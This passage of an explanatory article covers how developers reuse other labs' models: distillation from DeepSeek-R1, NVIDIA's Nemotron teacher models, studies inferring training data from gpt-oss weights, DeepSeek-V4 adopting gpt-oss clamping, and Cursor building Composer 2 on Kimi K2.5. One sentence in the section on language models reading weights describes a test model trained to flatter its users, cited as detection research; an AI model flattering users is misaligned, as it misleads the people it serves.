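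Anyone who repeated this exercise got a model that could solve competition mathematics. They did not learn how to choose questions for reinforcement learning, design rewards or keep a long run stable, and they had nothing to copy for problems that R1 could not solve. DeepSeek likewise concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going further might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It also found that adding reinforcement learning improved the distilled models significantly, and left that work to others.

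### Open models as NVIDIA's teachers

The chip company NVIDIA has described in detail how it trains its Nemotron models using other companies' open models. For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), it cut Meta's Llama 3.1 from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion by training more efficient replacements for individual blocks to imitate the originals, which nobody could do through an API. It then used 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of further pretraining to recover the lost performance. The smaller model scored 88.1 on MMLU, against 88.6 for the original.

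NVIDIA used R1 at the fine-tuning stage. It assembled 33 million examples, including 3.9 million with long reasoning that R1 generated. Qwen and Llama models generated most of the rest, which were short answers for users who had switched reasoning off. For each mathematics problem, NVIDIA sampled 16 solutions from R1 and discarded those that did not reach the expected answer. Programming results kept improving as the team increased the number of examples from 25,000 to 736,000.

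Careful work on the training examples raised the student model's score. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both used R1 to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. After fine-tuning alone, DeepSeek's version scored 50.4 on AIME 2024 and NVIDIA's scored 62.5.

A year later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a model that NVIDIA had pretrained itself, a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used open models even to help prepare the pretraining data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote factual questions from Wikipedia articles, summarised 5.4 million court decisions and sorted passages of legal text. When NVIDIA added the legal data to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, its average on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. That gain can't all be attributed to Qwen3, because the legal data also included regulations and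 contracts that no model had rewritten. The factual questions raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.2 to 50.2.

In fine-tuning, NVIDIA used different teachers for different skills:

| Skill | Outside teachers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 3.7 million, plus proofs |
| Competitive programming | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 million |
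| Working in a terminal | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 370,000 |
| Web search | MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, GLM-5.1, gpt-oss-120b | 21,700 from gpt-oss-120b; others not given |
| Fixing software bugs | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder | Not given |
| Conversation | GLM-5 | Not given |

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, followed by on-policy distillation from more than ten specialised teachers it had trained itself. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 share this practice. For each token the student wrote, the training software computed log T − log S, where T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and student gave the token. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the result is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. NVIDIA took text from outside models but probabilities from its own, probably because its own models shared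 a vocabulary.

NVIDIA reports that the finished model is about as accurate as GLM-5.1, one of its teachers, and generates long answers up to six times as fast. But the teachers could not help with pretraining, which went wrong twice. The error began to climb after about 8 trillion tokens because engineers had lowered the precision of one calculation to save time. It climbed again at around 16 trillion, and the team never found the cause. They went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate sooner and decided to stop at 20 trillion tokens.

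NVIDIA publishes much of its training data, so other developers can inherit indirectly from the teacher models NVIDIA used. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's specialised and instruction-style datasets make up 12.7% of its model's training mixture. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model trained on such data, notes that DeepSeek and Qwen models generated much of it. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that data has to follow the DeepSeek and Qwen licences, even if they have never run those models.

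### Passing the teacher

NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that distillation sets an upper bound on what a student model can do. After fine-tuning on R1's solutions, its 253-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 66.4 on GPQA Diamond, below R1's 71.5, which is consistent with that limit. NVIDIA then trained the model with DeepSeek's GRPO on questions that a smaller Nemotron answered correctly less than three quarters of the time, and its score rose to 76.0, above R1's.

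Distillation let NVIDIA skip the early part of the work, but to surpass R1 it still had to run large-scale reinforcement learning, with software it had adapted for the purpose. This stage took about 140,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 147,000 DeepSeek reported for R1, although the chips differed. NVIDIA ran it only for its largest model, because small models had gained more from distillation in preliminary experiments.

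Filtering could in principle make a student better than its teacher without any reinforcement learning. If R1 solved a problem one time in ten, 16 attempts would include at least one right answer 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The student would train only on the right answers, which would make its examples more accurate than R1's usual output. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA did something similar with GPU programs, generating several candidates for each task and keeping the fastest that worked.

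In October 2026, Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University ran controlled tests of filtering and of using several teachers. They took four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train specialised copies of each as teachers. One set of three teachers covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries. The other covered three agent tasks: household tasks in a text-based simulation, online shopping and database queries. For each set, they trained a fresh copy of the original model to combine the three teachers' skills, and measured how much of the best teacher's improvement this student acquired.

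Discarding wrong answers raised that share by 6.5 to 7 percentage points for 8-billion-parameter students trained on text, but the students still did not surpass their teachers. The team tried four methods, the fourth being a hybrid of on-policy distillation and recorded teacher histories. Across the methods, models and sets of tasks, the students acquired an average of between 93.3% and 99.3% of the improvement. Such a student is better across all the subjects than any one of its three specialist teachers, but it does not beat the specialists at their own subjects. When the team instead trained one model on all the tasks with reinforcement learning, that model passed 100% in five of eight cases.

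Combining teachers also takes skill. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to combine specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following into one 3-billion-parameter model. At first the student acquired only 35.6% of the available improvement. Instruction-following tasks made up a fifth of the prompts, but their answers were so short that they supplied less than 1% of the training tokens. Correcting this imbalance and two other problems raised the figure to 83.4%.

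### What the student loses

Students also forget. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter distilled model from Meta's Llama 3.3, so the two models' scores, which NVIDIA lists in *Llama-Nemotron*, give a before and after:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | After training on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.8 | 70.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 65.2 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 60.4 | 65.5 |
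| Following instructions (IFEval) | 92.1 | 85.1 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 72.9 | 65.4 |

The distilled model got better at reasoning and calling tools, but worse at conversation and following instructions. NVIDIA saw a similar drop in instruction following when it trained its 49-billion-parameter model on R1's reasoning, and reversed most of it with a short run of reinforcement learning.

Xie and colleagues measured these out-of-domain losses on tests that their teachers had not specialised in. When teacher and student were the same size, the average loss across all models and tasks was 3.6 points for training on text, 4.0 for probability matching and 2.5 for on-policy distillation. Larger teachers made the choice of method matter much more. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student learning the three agent tasks:

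| Method | Teachers' improvement acquired (1.7B teachers) | Change on other tests | Teachers' improvement acquired (8B teachers) | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | 98.3% | −5.4 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| Probability matching | 96.8% | −4.1 | 93.0% | −11.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 96.8% | −2.1 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

The student learned to copy the larger teachers' text very well but became much worse at everything else. A plausible reason is that a larger model writes in ways the student rarely would, so training has to change the student a lot. In on-policy distillation, the student trains only on its own answers, which keeps it closer to its original behavior but also means it learns less.

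On-policy distillation also took more compute. For the 8-billion-parameter student, it used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as training on text, not counting the one-time compute for generating that text. Xie and colleagues also reran four published experiments in which on-policy distillation had outperformed training on text. When they filtered the text and tuned the learning rate for text training separately, the gap shrank in all four. In the rerun of Gao's experiment, text training scored 32.1 and on-policy distillation 32.6, compared with the 25.7 and 31.2 that Gao and colleagues had reported.

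If training on text works nearly as well as methods that need the teacher's probabilities, a developer who withholds the weights but sells access to visible reasoning still provides most of what a student can use. This conclusion is tentative because the main experiments paired teachers and students from the same model family, while R1 and Llama come from different families. Weights are also more practical for anyone who wants millions of examples, since nobody can cut off access to a model running on the user's own machines.

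### The dispute over Chinese models

R1's influence on its students is easy to establish because the students' makers announced it. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese laboratories owe their progress to closed American models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, writes that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and it is unclear who would pay for the exploration if closed companies stopped. He does not claim that the accusations are true. Some people doubt them because of the timing and because distillation may not be effective enough, while others think they have found evidence.

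Nathan Lambert, who used to train open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (July 2026) that distillation from closed models contributed at most a relatively small amount to K3. Lambert, who had visited Moonshot, thinks its staff solve many of the same problems as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also credits improvements in architecture, which nobody can copy from a model's answers. But he accepts that catching up costs less than inventing the next paradigm, and that a student can outperform its teacher.

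Lambert's point about infrastructure, which Epoch AI cites, implies that distillation matters less as training shifts to reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen, the copy that learned from R1 beat the copy trained by reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict him. But that model had 32 billion parameters, and a far stronger teacher was available. A laboratory near the frontier has few teachers better than its own models, and the best closed models may not expose their reasoning. Its position is closer to NVIDIA's, whose 253-billion-parameter model needed reinforcement learning to surpass R1.

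Even so, distillation remains part of training. NVIDIA's latest model uses it in fine-tuning and again at the end, to combine skills that NVIDIA's own teacher models had gained largely through reinforcement learning. Lambert's argument implies only that other companies' models will play a smaller role.

NVIDIA's example also counts against the view that distillation is a Chinese shortcut. NVIDIA is an American company, and most of the outside teacher models it names are Chinese. Those models generated millions of its examples, but NVIDIA still had to do a pretraining run of about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as V3's. Chinese laboratories that trained on American models' answers would have had to do the same kind of work.

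To measure how much closed teacher models contributed, a laboratory would have to train the same base model twice, once with the teachers' outputs and once without, much as DeepSeek did with R1 and Qwen. A laboratory that had violated a provider's terms by using such outputs would have little reason to publish the result.

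## gpt-oss: what can be read from weights when the recipe is withheld

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are reasoning models, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and sell them. The larger one, which NVIDIA later used as a teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 95.8% on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8%.

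Meta and DeepSeek had published long accounts of how they trained their best-known open models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published a model card mostly about safety tests and benchmark scores, so an outsider who wanted to know how it had trained the models had to work largely from the released files.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the architecture in about a page. Both models are mixtures of experts. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. In each layer, a router sends each token to four of 128 experts, so only 5.1 billion parameters are used for each token. Half the layers attend to the whole text and half only to the latest 128 tokens.

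The gpt-oss model card describes the pretraining data in three sentences. OpenAI used trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially about biological weapons, and set a cutoff of June 2024. For post-training, it used reinforcement learning similar to that behind its o3 model, which it had not described in detail either. The card doesn't give the data mixture, learning rate, batch size or exact number of tokens.

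OpenAI gives one figure for the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so the run used at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, which by the usual estimate require about 3.1 × 10¹⁰ operations per training token. If the GPUs ran at 40% of their maximum speed, OpenAI could have trained the model on about 98 trillion tokens, and at 10%, on about 25 trillion. The hours may also include reinforcement learning, which would lower both token counts. An outsider therefore can't determine even the number of training tokens, which Meta and DeepSeek stated for their models.

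### Sizes, formats and working code

The layer sizes are certain. Each expert has three 2,880 by 2,880 matrices, which together hold 24.9 million parameters, and 128 experts in each of 36 layers make 114.66 billion. The routers and small correction terms bring this to the 114.71 billion in OpenAI's model card. OpenAI stored the experts in a format called MXFP4, in which 32 four-bit numbers share an eight-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. This lets the model fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

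OpenAI very probably began by training on passages of 4,096 tokens and extended the length later. The configuration, reproduced in teaching material from Oakland University, also lists an initial context length of 4,096 tokens and a scaling factor of 32. Their product, 131,072 tokens, is the longest text the model accepts. OpenAI had to publish both numbers because the software uses them to encode the position of each word.

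The code that runs the model contains design choices that the card barely explains. One is the attention sink. Because the proportions in ordinary attention always add up to one, a head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. OpenAI gave each head a learned number s and computed the proportion for token j as:

exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(s))

Here zⱼ is the head's score for token j. If three tokens all score 0, ordinary attention gives each a third of the weight. With s = 2, each gets about 10%, and the other 71% is not assigned to any token.

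Rivals could copy the sink immediately, but they had to test for themselves whether it helped. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, credits gpt-oss for the design and reports that the sink greatly improved a model in which many layers attend only to nearby tokens. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), MiniMax tried a sink like OpenAI's in a different kind of attention, saw no consistent gain and left it out. The results probably differed because the rest of the two companies' designs differed.

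Some training choices leave no trace in the code for running a model. One example is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. GPT-2 used it, but later models generally don't. In *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, Raschka explains that models now see each token only once, so they run little risk of memorising their data. He is very probably right, but the code can look the same whether or not the developer used dropout, because dropout operates only during training.

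Load balancing is similar. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS*, a guide to the company's software for running and fine-tuning the models, lists routing without a load-balancing penalty, but that setting describes NVIDIA's software. OpenAI presumably had some way to spread work across 128 experts during pretraining, but its model card doesn't mention one.

### Spam phrases among the tokens

Traces of the training text are harder to interpret. OpenAI had been using nearly the same tokenizer since GPT-4o, and people had already noticed that it contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. A long phrase gets its own token when it is common in the sample of text used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI's sample must therefore have contained a lot of spam, but OpenAI may not have trained its models on the same text.

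The weights also include an embedding for each token, the list of 2,880 numbers that represents it when it enters the model. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* measures the length of each embedding, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. About 936 tokens have embeddings of length around 2, while many others exceed 200. The tokens with short embeddings include some that OpenAI had reserved for future use, so they probably never occurred in training. Developers usually apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and nothing would have offset that shrinkage for tokens that never occurred.

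The longest embeddings include those for common words in reasoning and programming, such as "accordingly" and "code", but also those for many of the spam phrases. The same analysis tested about 50 of these phrases by asking OpenAI's models to translate each one four times. gpt-oss-120b translated ten of them correctly all four times. A model can hardly translate a token it never saw in training, so OpenAI's training data very likely included those ten. The phrases that OpenAI's models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Some GitHub projects keep lists of phrases to block, which could be the source, but a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

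This is good detective work, and it also gives evidence about GPT-5, a closed model with the same tokenizer. But a rival would get little from it, because the few spam phrases that got through OpenAI's filters don't reveal what share of the data was code, which websites OpenAI preferred or how many times it repeated them.

### Choosing substitute data from two checkpoints

A more ambitious approach starts from two sets of weights, one from before a stage of training and one from after it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use the difference between them to look for public text that would have a similar effect to the undisclosed data. Their method, SELECT, has five steps:

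1. Collect a large set of public texts, and have the fine-tuned model label them if the task needs labels.
2. For each text, calculate how one step of training on it would change the weights. To save computation, use only the last layer and compress the result to a few thousand numbers.
3. Repeat this at several points on a straight line between the two models, which stand in for the missing checkpoints.
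4. Add texts one at a time, choosing those whose combined effect points most directly from the base model to the fine-tuned one.
5. Train a copy of the base model on the chosen texts.

The fourth step considers combined effects because the best individual texts are often nearly the same. Suppose a model has only two weights and fine-tuning raised both by the same amount, so the target direction is (1, 1). Texts A and B would each change the weights by (3, 1), and text C by (0, 2). Individually, A and B move the model furthest in the target direction, but together they give (6, 2), which changes the first weight three times as much as the second. A and C together give (3, 3), which matches the target direction.

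The team tested SELECT on three tasks in which GPT-2 sorts texts into categories, and on small Llama models fine-tuned on web documents. For the Llama models the measure is perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is hesitating between, so lower is better:

| Test | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 categories), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
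| Encyclopedia topics (14 categories), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (2 categories), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

SELECT closed nearly two thirds of the gap on news topics with only 1,000 texts, compared with 10,000 in the original data. It did much worse on the other two sorting tasks. For the smaller Llama, simply picking the texts most predictable to the model gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost as good as SELECT's 2.61.

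The texts SELECT chose also resembled the hidden ones hardly more than random texts did. On news topics, the measured distance between the two datasets fell only from 1.11 to 1.07, while a selection made up entirely of original examples would have scored about 0.69. SELECT found different data that trained a similar model. Such data may be enough for a rival, but it is weak evidence of what the original developer used.

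Morris and colleagues assume that the outsider has the base model and knows how the developer fine-tuned it, including the number of steps. OpenAI released no base version of gpt-oss, so outsiders can't calculate the difference in weights that SELECT needs. Developers don't usually publish the random weights that pretraining starts from either. DeepSeek did release V3's base model, so outsiders could try the method on R1, but DeepSeek trained R1 from that base with two rounds of reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

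### Estimating a mixture with WARP

A rival might settle for knowing the proportions of the data. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate these from a base model and a fine-tuned one. They create 15 intermediate models by mixing the two sets of weights:

intermediate model = (1 − α) × base + α × fine-tuned, with α rising from near 0 to near 1

At each intermediate model, the method takes sample texts from every category that the hidden data might include and scores each text by how strongly training on it would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. Texts from a category that made up much of the hidden data should score higher. The method then averages the scores by category and converts them into percentages, using either a fixed formula or a small network trained on models whose data mixtures are known.

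To test WARP, the team fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets. The categories were those within a dataset, such as sports and business in a collection of news. The error is the average difference between the estimated and true share of a category:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
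| Count texts that the fine-tuned model predicts better than the base does | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The results are better than guessing, but an error of 0.104 is large. The first LLaMA's data came from seven sources with an average share of 14%. An estimate typically off by 10 percentage points could easily put Wikipedia's 4.5% share near C4's 15%. WARP also needs samples from the right sources, so someone has to know or guess the sources before estimating their shares.

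Like SELECT, WARP needs a base checkpoint, which rules out gpt-oss. Huang and colleagues leave large language models to future work because developers train them in several stages with different goals, and a straight line between two models may not be a useful substitute for that path. In their small tests, however, WARP did better with artificial intermediate models along such a line than with real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which gave errors of 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2. They suspect the real path was noisier.

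### Asking a language model to read the weights

In 2026 a group at MIT reported giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of other models as text, in work that *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises. Astra correctly named the game that each of four small networks played. But with only the weights, it failed all four times to distinguish a language model trained to flatter its users from a normal one. It succeeded once it could inspect the models' attention.

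Size is an obstacle to reading weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a test in which Astra reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse on networks of 3,457.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) examined whether a model that succeeds at this is following the network's calculations or recognising a familiar type of network. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which could not run code or use the networks.

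Claude correctly calculated that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Each of these networks keeps running averages that retain 90% of their old value at every step, so 73% (0.9³) of the starting value remains after three steps. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% would remain.

Claude was much worse at working out what the networks had learned. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of pictures of animals and vehicles, and named all ten categories in the right order. When Ahmed renumbered the categories without changing the network's accuracy, Claude still found the group of outputs that belonged together, but it misidentified all nine pairs of categories it interpreted because it assumed the standard order. It identified a network trained on fast-food photos as CIFAR-10. It also said, with 70% confidence, that a satellite-image classifier with 99.6%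 accuracy recognised animals.

Most of these tests ran only once, and it may be unreasonable to expect a model to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator. A model with tools might do much better. But gpt-oss-120b has almost a million times as many weights, and a rival would want to know its training data and schedule, which are harder to infer than its purpose.

### How clamping reached DeepSeek-V4

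The clearest known case of gpt-oss improving a rival's frontier model involves a small change to the feed-forward layers. In SwiGLU, two matrices each turn the numbers that represent a token into a longer or shorter list. At each position, the layer takes the gate g from the first list and the linear part u from the second and multiplies them as the table shows, where the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A third matrix then restores the original width.

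| Version | Gate g | Linear part u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SwiGLU | No limit | No limit | g × σ(g) × u |
| gpt-oss | At most 7 | −7 to 7 | g × σ(1.702 × g) × (u + 1) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | At most 10 | −10 to 10 | g × σ(g) × u |

Because the layer multiplies g by u, the result can be very large when both are large. With g = 40 and u = 30, ordinary SwiGLU gives 1,200. DeepSeek-V4 first reduces both numbers to 10, so the result is 100. With more typical values such as g = 2 and u = 3, both versions give 5.3. The gate needs no lower limit because g × σ(g) never falls below about −0.28. Clamping also removes the training signal to push a number further past its limit, because further increases don't change the output.

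DeepSeek (2026) adopted clamping because its training error kept jumping, and returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped the jumps only temporarily. Its engineers traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Clamping removed these values and made training much steadier without harming the model. DeepSeek used it throughout the training of both V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It credits OpenAI's model card for clamping, and both OpenAI and earlier research for the attention sink.

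DeepSeek can't have learned much about clamping from the card. A footnote describes OpenAI's version of SwiGLU as unconventional and mentions clamping, but doesn't give the numbers OpenAI clamped, the limits or the reason. Those details are in the code that runs the model. Copies of it, such as *modeling_gpt_oss.py*, limit the gate only from above and the linear part on both sides, exactly as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek may have cited the card simply because researchers usually cite a model's paper.

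DeepSeek therefore most likely got the arrangement from the code, either directly or through someone else's description. NVIDIA, for example, says in its guide that the limit of 7 is for stability. DeepSeek could also have worked out the same arrangement from the footnote, since the gate doesn't need a lower limit.

The clamp is an instruction in the code and can't be read from the weight matrices, which look like any others. But releasing the weights meant releasing the code too, because the model would give wrong answers if people ran it without the limits. A developer that publishes working weights must therefore disclose every step of the calculation, including details it could leave out of a written description. As with V3, the weights also showed that the design worked.

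DeepSeek still had to work out what the clamp was good for. Costello and Hsu noticed the unexplained constants within days of the release, in a post for the company Ceramic AI (*What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, 2025). They guessed that the limits control extreme values and that the factor of 1.702 imitates GELU, a function OpenAI had long preferred. When they trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, OpenAI's version did slightly worse than ordinary SwiGLU. When they let training choose the constants separately for each layer, the model reached the same error perhaps 20% faster, and the limits it learned were tighter in the lower layers than in the higher ones.

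OpenAI's clamp could solve a problem DeepSeek had in training a model over a thousand times larger than the one in the first result. A small laboratory might reasonably have concluded from that result that the clamp was useless. Some of the repairs to GRPO similarly mattered only in long runs. DeepSeek chose its own limits for the clamp, and its account of clamping doesn't mention OpenAI's factor of 1.702 or the added 1.

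How much DeepSeek gained is uncertain, because it also introduced a second remedy, which temporarily changed how the routers worked after each jump in the error, and it gives no separate results for clamping. It also admits that it doesn't really understand why either remedy works. Clamping in general was not new, and DeepSeek cites earlier examples, including Google's Gemma 2.

Limiting extreme values doesn't always help either. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), clipping them directly at 100 or lower made training fail early, and a version that did not fail with clipping at 10 ended up slightly worse. DeepSeek's clamp acts before the layer's third matrix, which can still enlarge the numbers, so the two findings may be compatible. They suggest that where a developer applies the limit matters, and OpenAI's code showed a place that had worked.

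Other developers may also have found the clamp useful. The inference program vLLM includes the same operation, under the name SwiGLU-OAI, in its code for MiniMax-M3. By then several Chinese developers had adopted at least one unusual part of gpt-oss, without learning anything more about OpenAI's data.

### Many histories, one set of weights

Better tools may recover more from weights than SELECT and WARP do, but no tool can recover everything. A trained weight is its starting value plus all the changes made during training, and many different combinations of these can add up to the same final value.

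The 936 tokens that gpt-oss probably never saw make a good example, because nothing but weight decay should have changed their embeddings. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, then after n steps:

final length = starting length × (1 − η × λ)ⁿ

Suppose the starting length was 54, which is what 2,880 random numbers of typical size 1 would give, and λ was 0.1, a common choice. Reducing the length to 2 would then take about 110,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0003, or about 220,000 at 0.00015. The embeddings fit both histories equally well, along with many others that have a different starting length or decay. Someone who knew the learning rate could estimate the number of steps, but OpenAI disclosed neither. The learning rate also normally changes during training, and the formula gives at best its average.

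Other parts of the history leave no trace in the weights. If a team returns to an earlier checkpoint after a failure, training resumes from the weights saved there, which the abandoned steps did not affect. The small models that a team trains to compare designs are separate files, which it usually doesn't release. The released model would be the same whether OpenAI tried limits of 5 and 20 before settling on 7 or tried only 7.

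Rounding removes more information. About 98% of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are stored in MXFP4, which represents each number with one of 16 bit patterns and a scale shared with other numbers. Two training runs that ended with slightly different weights could produce the same file after rounding.

In practice, an outsider with the weights can only narrow the training history down to those that would produce a similar model, and there are a great many of those. The exact weights might in principle rule out nearly every history except the true one, because two complete training runs would almost never produce the same 117 billion numbers. But the only general way to check a proposed history is to run the training it describes, which for gpt-oss-120b would take 2.1 million GPU-hours per attempt. The outsider would also need the same starting numbers and the same texts in the same order, since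 a small difference early on can change all the later steps.

The experiments on smaller models support this. Morris and colleagues trained similar models on texts that did not overlap with the originals. Different architectures can also produce similar results. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares ordinary SwiGLU with a version that limits the effect of large gate values throughout training, and finds nearly the same prediction error. But imposing such limits on finished SwiGLU models made them worse, because they had come to depend on large values. Similarly, if an outsider removed the clamp from gpt-oss and its scores fell, that would show that the finished model depends on the clamp, but not that OpenAI needed it to train a good model.

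This protects OpenAI less than it might seem to, because a rival doesn't need to recover OpenAI's training history if it can find another recipe that works, as ByteDance did when it filled the gaps in DeepSeek's account of GRPO. But the rival can't get guidance for that search from the weights, such as which learning rates ruined a run or which data turned out to be worthless. It has to run its own experiments to find out.

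## Kimi K2 as a base: building on weights someone else trained

A company that can't work out how a rival pretrained a model can skip pretraining, download the finished weights and train them further. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models are obvious candidates because they are large and good at programming, and their licence lets most companies modify and sell them. They use DeepSeek-V3's architecture with a few settings changed, but Moonshot published only the code for running them and kept back the code for training them.

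### Workshop Labs and the missing training code

In March 2026, Workshop Labs described its attempt to fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model, on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The weights take up about 594 gigabytes. The team found no working public code for training them and hit repeated faults in the existing tools. Those tools eventually processed 364 tokens a second but still could not train the routed experts, which hold more than 97% of K2's parameters.

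One obstacle to further training is that Moonshot stores the experts' weights as 4-bit integers, which can take only 16 values. That is precise enough for running the model but not for training, which changes each weight in many tiny steps. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart and a step should move a weight by 0.0001, rounding returns the weight to its old value every time. Moonshot kept full-precision weights while it prepared the model for 4-bit use, but the download contains the rounded ones. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need about 2 terabytes of memory, more than the 1.1 terabytes on a machine with eight H200s. A team with one such machine therefore has to leave the 4-bit weights unchanged and train small additional matrices alongside them, using software that can do this for 384 experts in every layer.

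On the forum Hacker News, addiefoote8, who worked on the project, wrote that Hugging Face's software looked messy to work with. The team instead added Kimi to PrimeRL, an open training program, and checked its version against Moonshot's own service. The team also had to change how the GPUs shared the work. At first the software spread every layer's weights over all the GPUs, and each GPU collected the whole layer when it needed it. For K2, this means collecting 384 experts to process tokens that use eight each. At 16 bits, one layer's experts would fill 34 of the 141 gigabytes on every GPU. The team switched to expert parallelism, in which each of eight GPUs keeps 48 of the layer's experts and the GPUs exchange tokens instead of weights. Each token is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes.

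With this and many smaller changes, the team raised training speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens a second on the same machine. That is 18 times as fast as the existing tools, so fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about four hours instead of three days. The team planned to publish the code within two weeks, after checking that such cheap training would not make dangerous biological capabilities much easier to get.

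None of these repairs required knowing how Moonshot had pretrained K2, and making them would do little to prepare a team to pretrain a similar model. At 6,660 tokens a second, training on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would take 74 years.

A company can also pay someone else to solve such problems. As soon as the cloud company Fireworks AI supported K2.5, the next version of K2, it offered selected customers reinforcement learning on all the model's weights (*Kimi K2.5 is Live on Fireworks*).

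### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Cursor, which sells a programming tool, built a much more ambitious product from K2.5. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2 as its own coding model, without mentioning Moonshot. A developer called Fynn found an internal identifier for K2.5 in responses from Cursor's servers and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the finding. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the launch announcement had left Kimi out.

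Cursor was using another company's weights, whereas 01.AI had copied an architecture and trained its own. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access to K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. K2.5's licence requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Digital Applied (2026) considers it unresolved how that clause applied to Cursor.

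The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names K2.5 as the base. Cursor compared it with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. K2.5 scored highest on Cursor's test of knowledge about programming libraries, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek was better at predicting Cursor's private code and at reconstructing a file after a long series of edits. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The team ignored scores on agent tasks because reinforcement learning can change them drastically.

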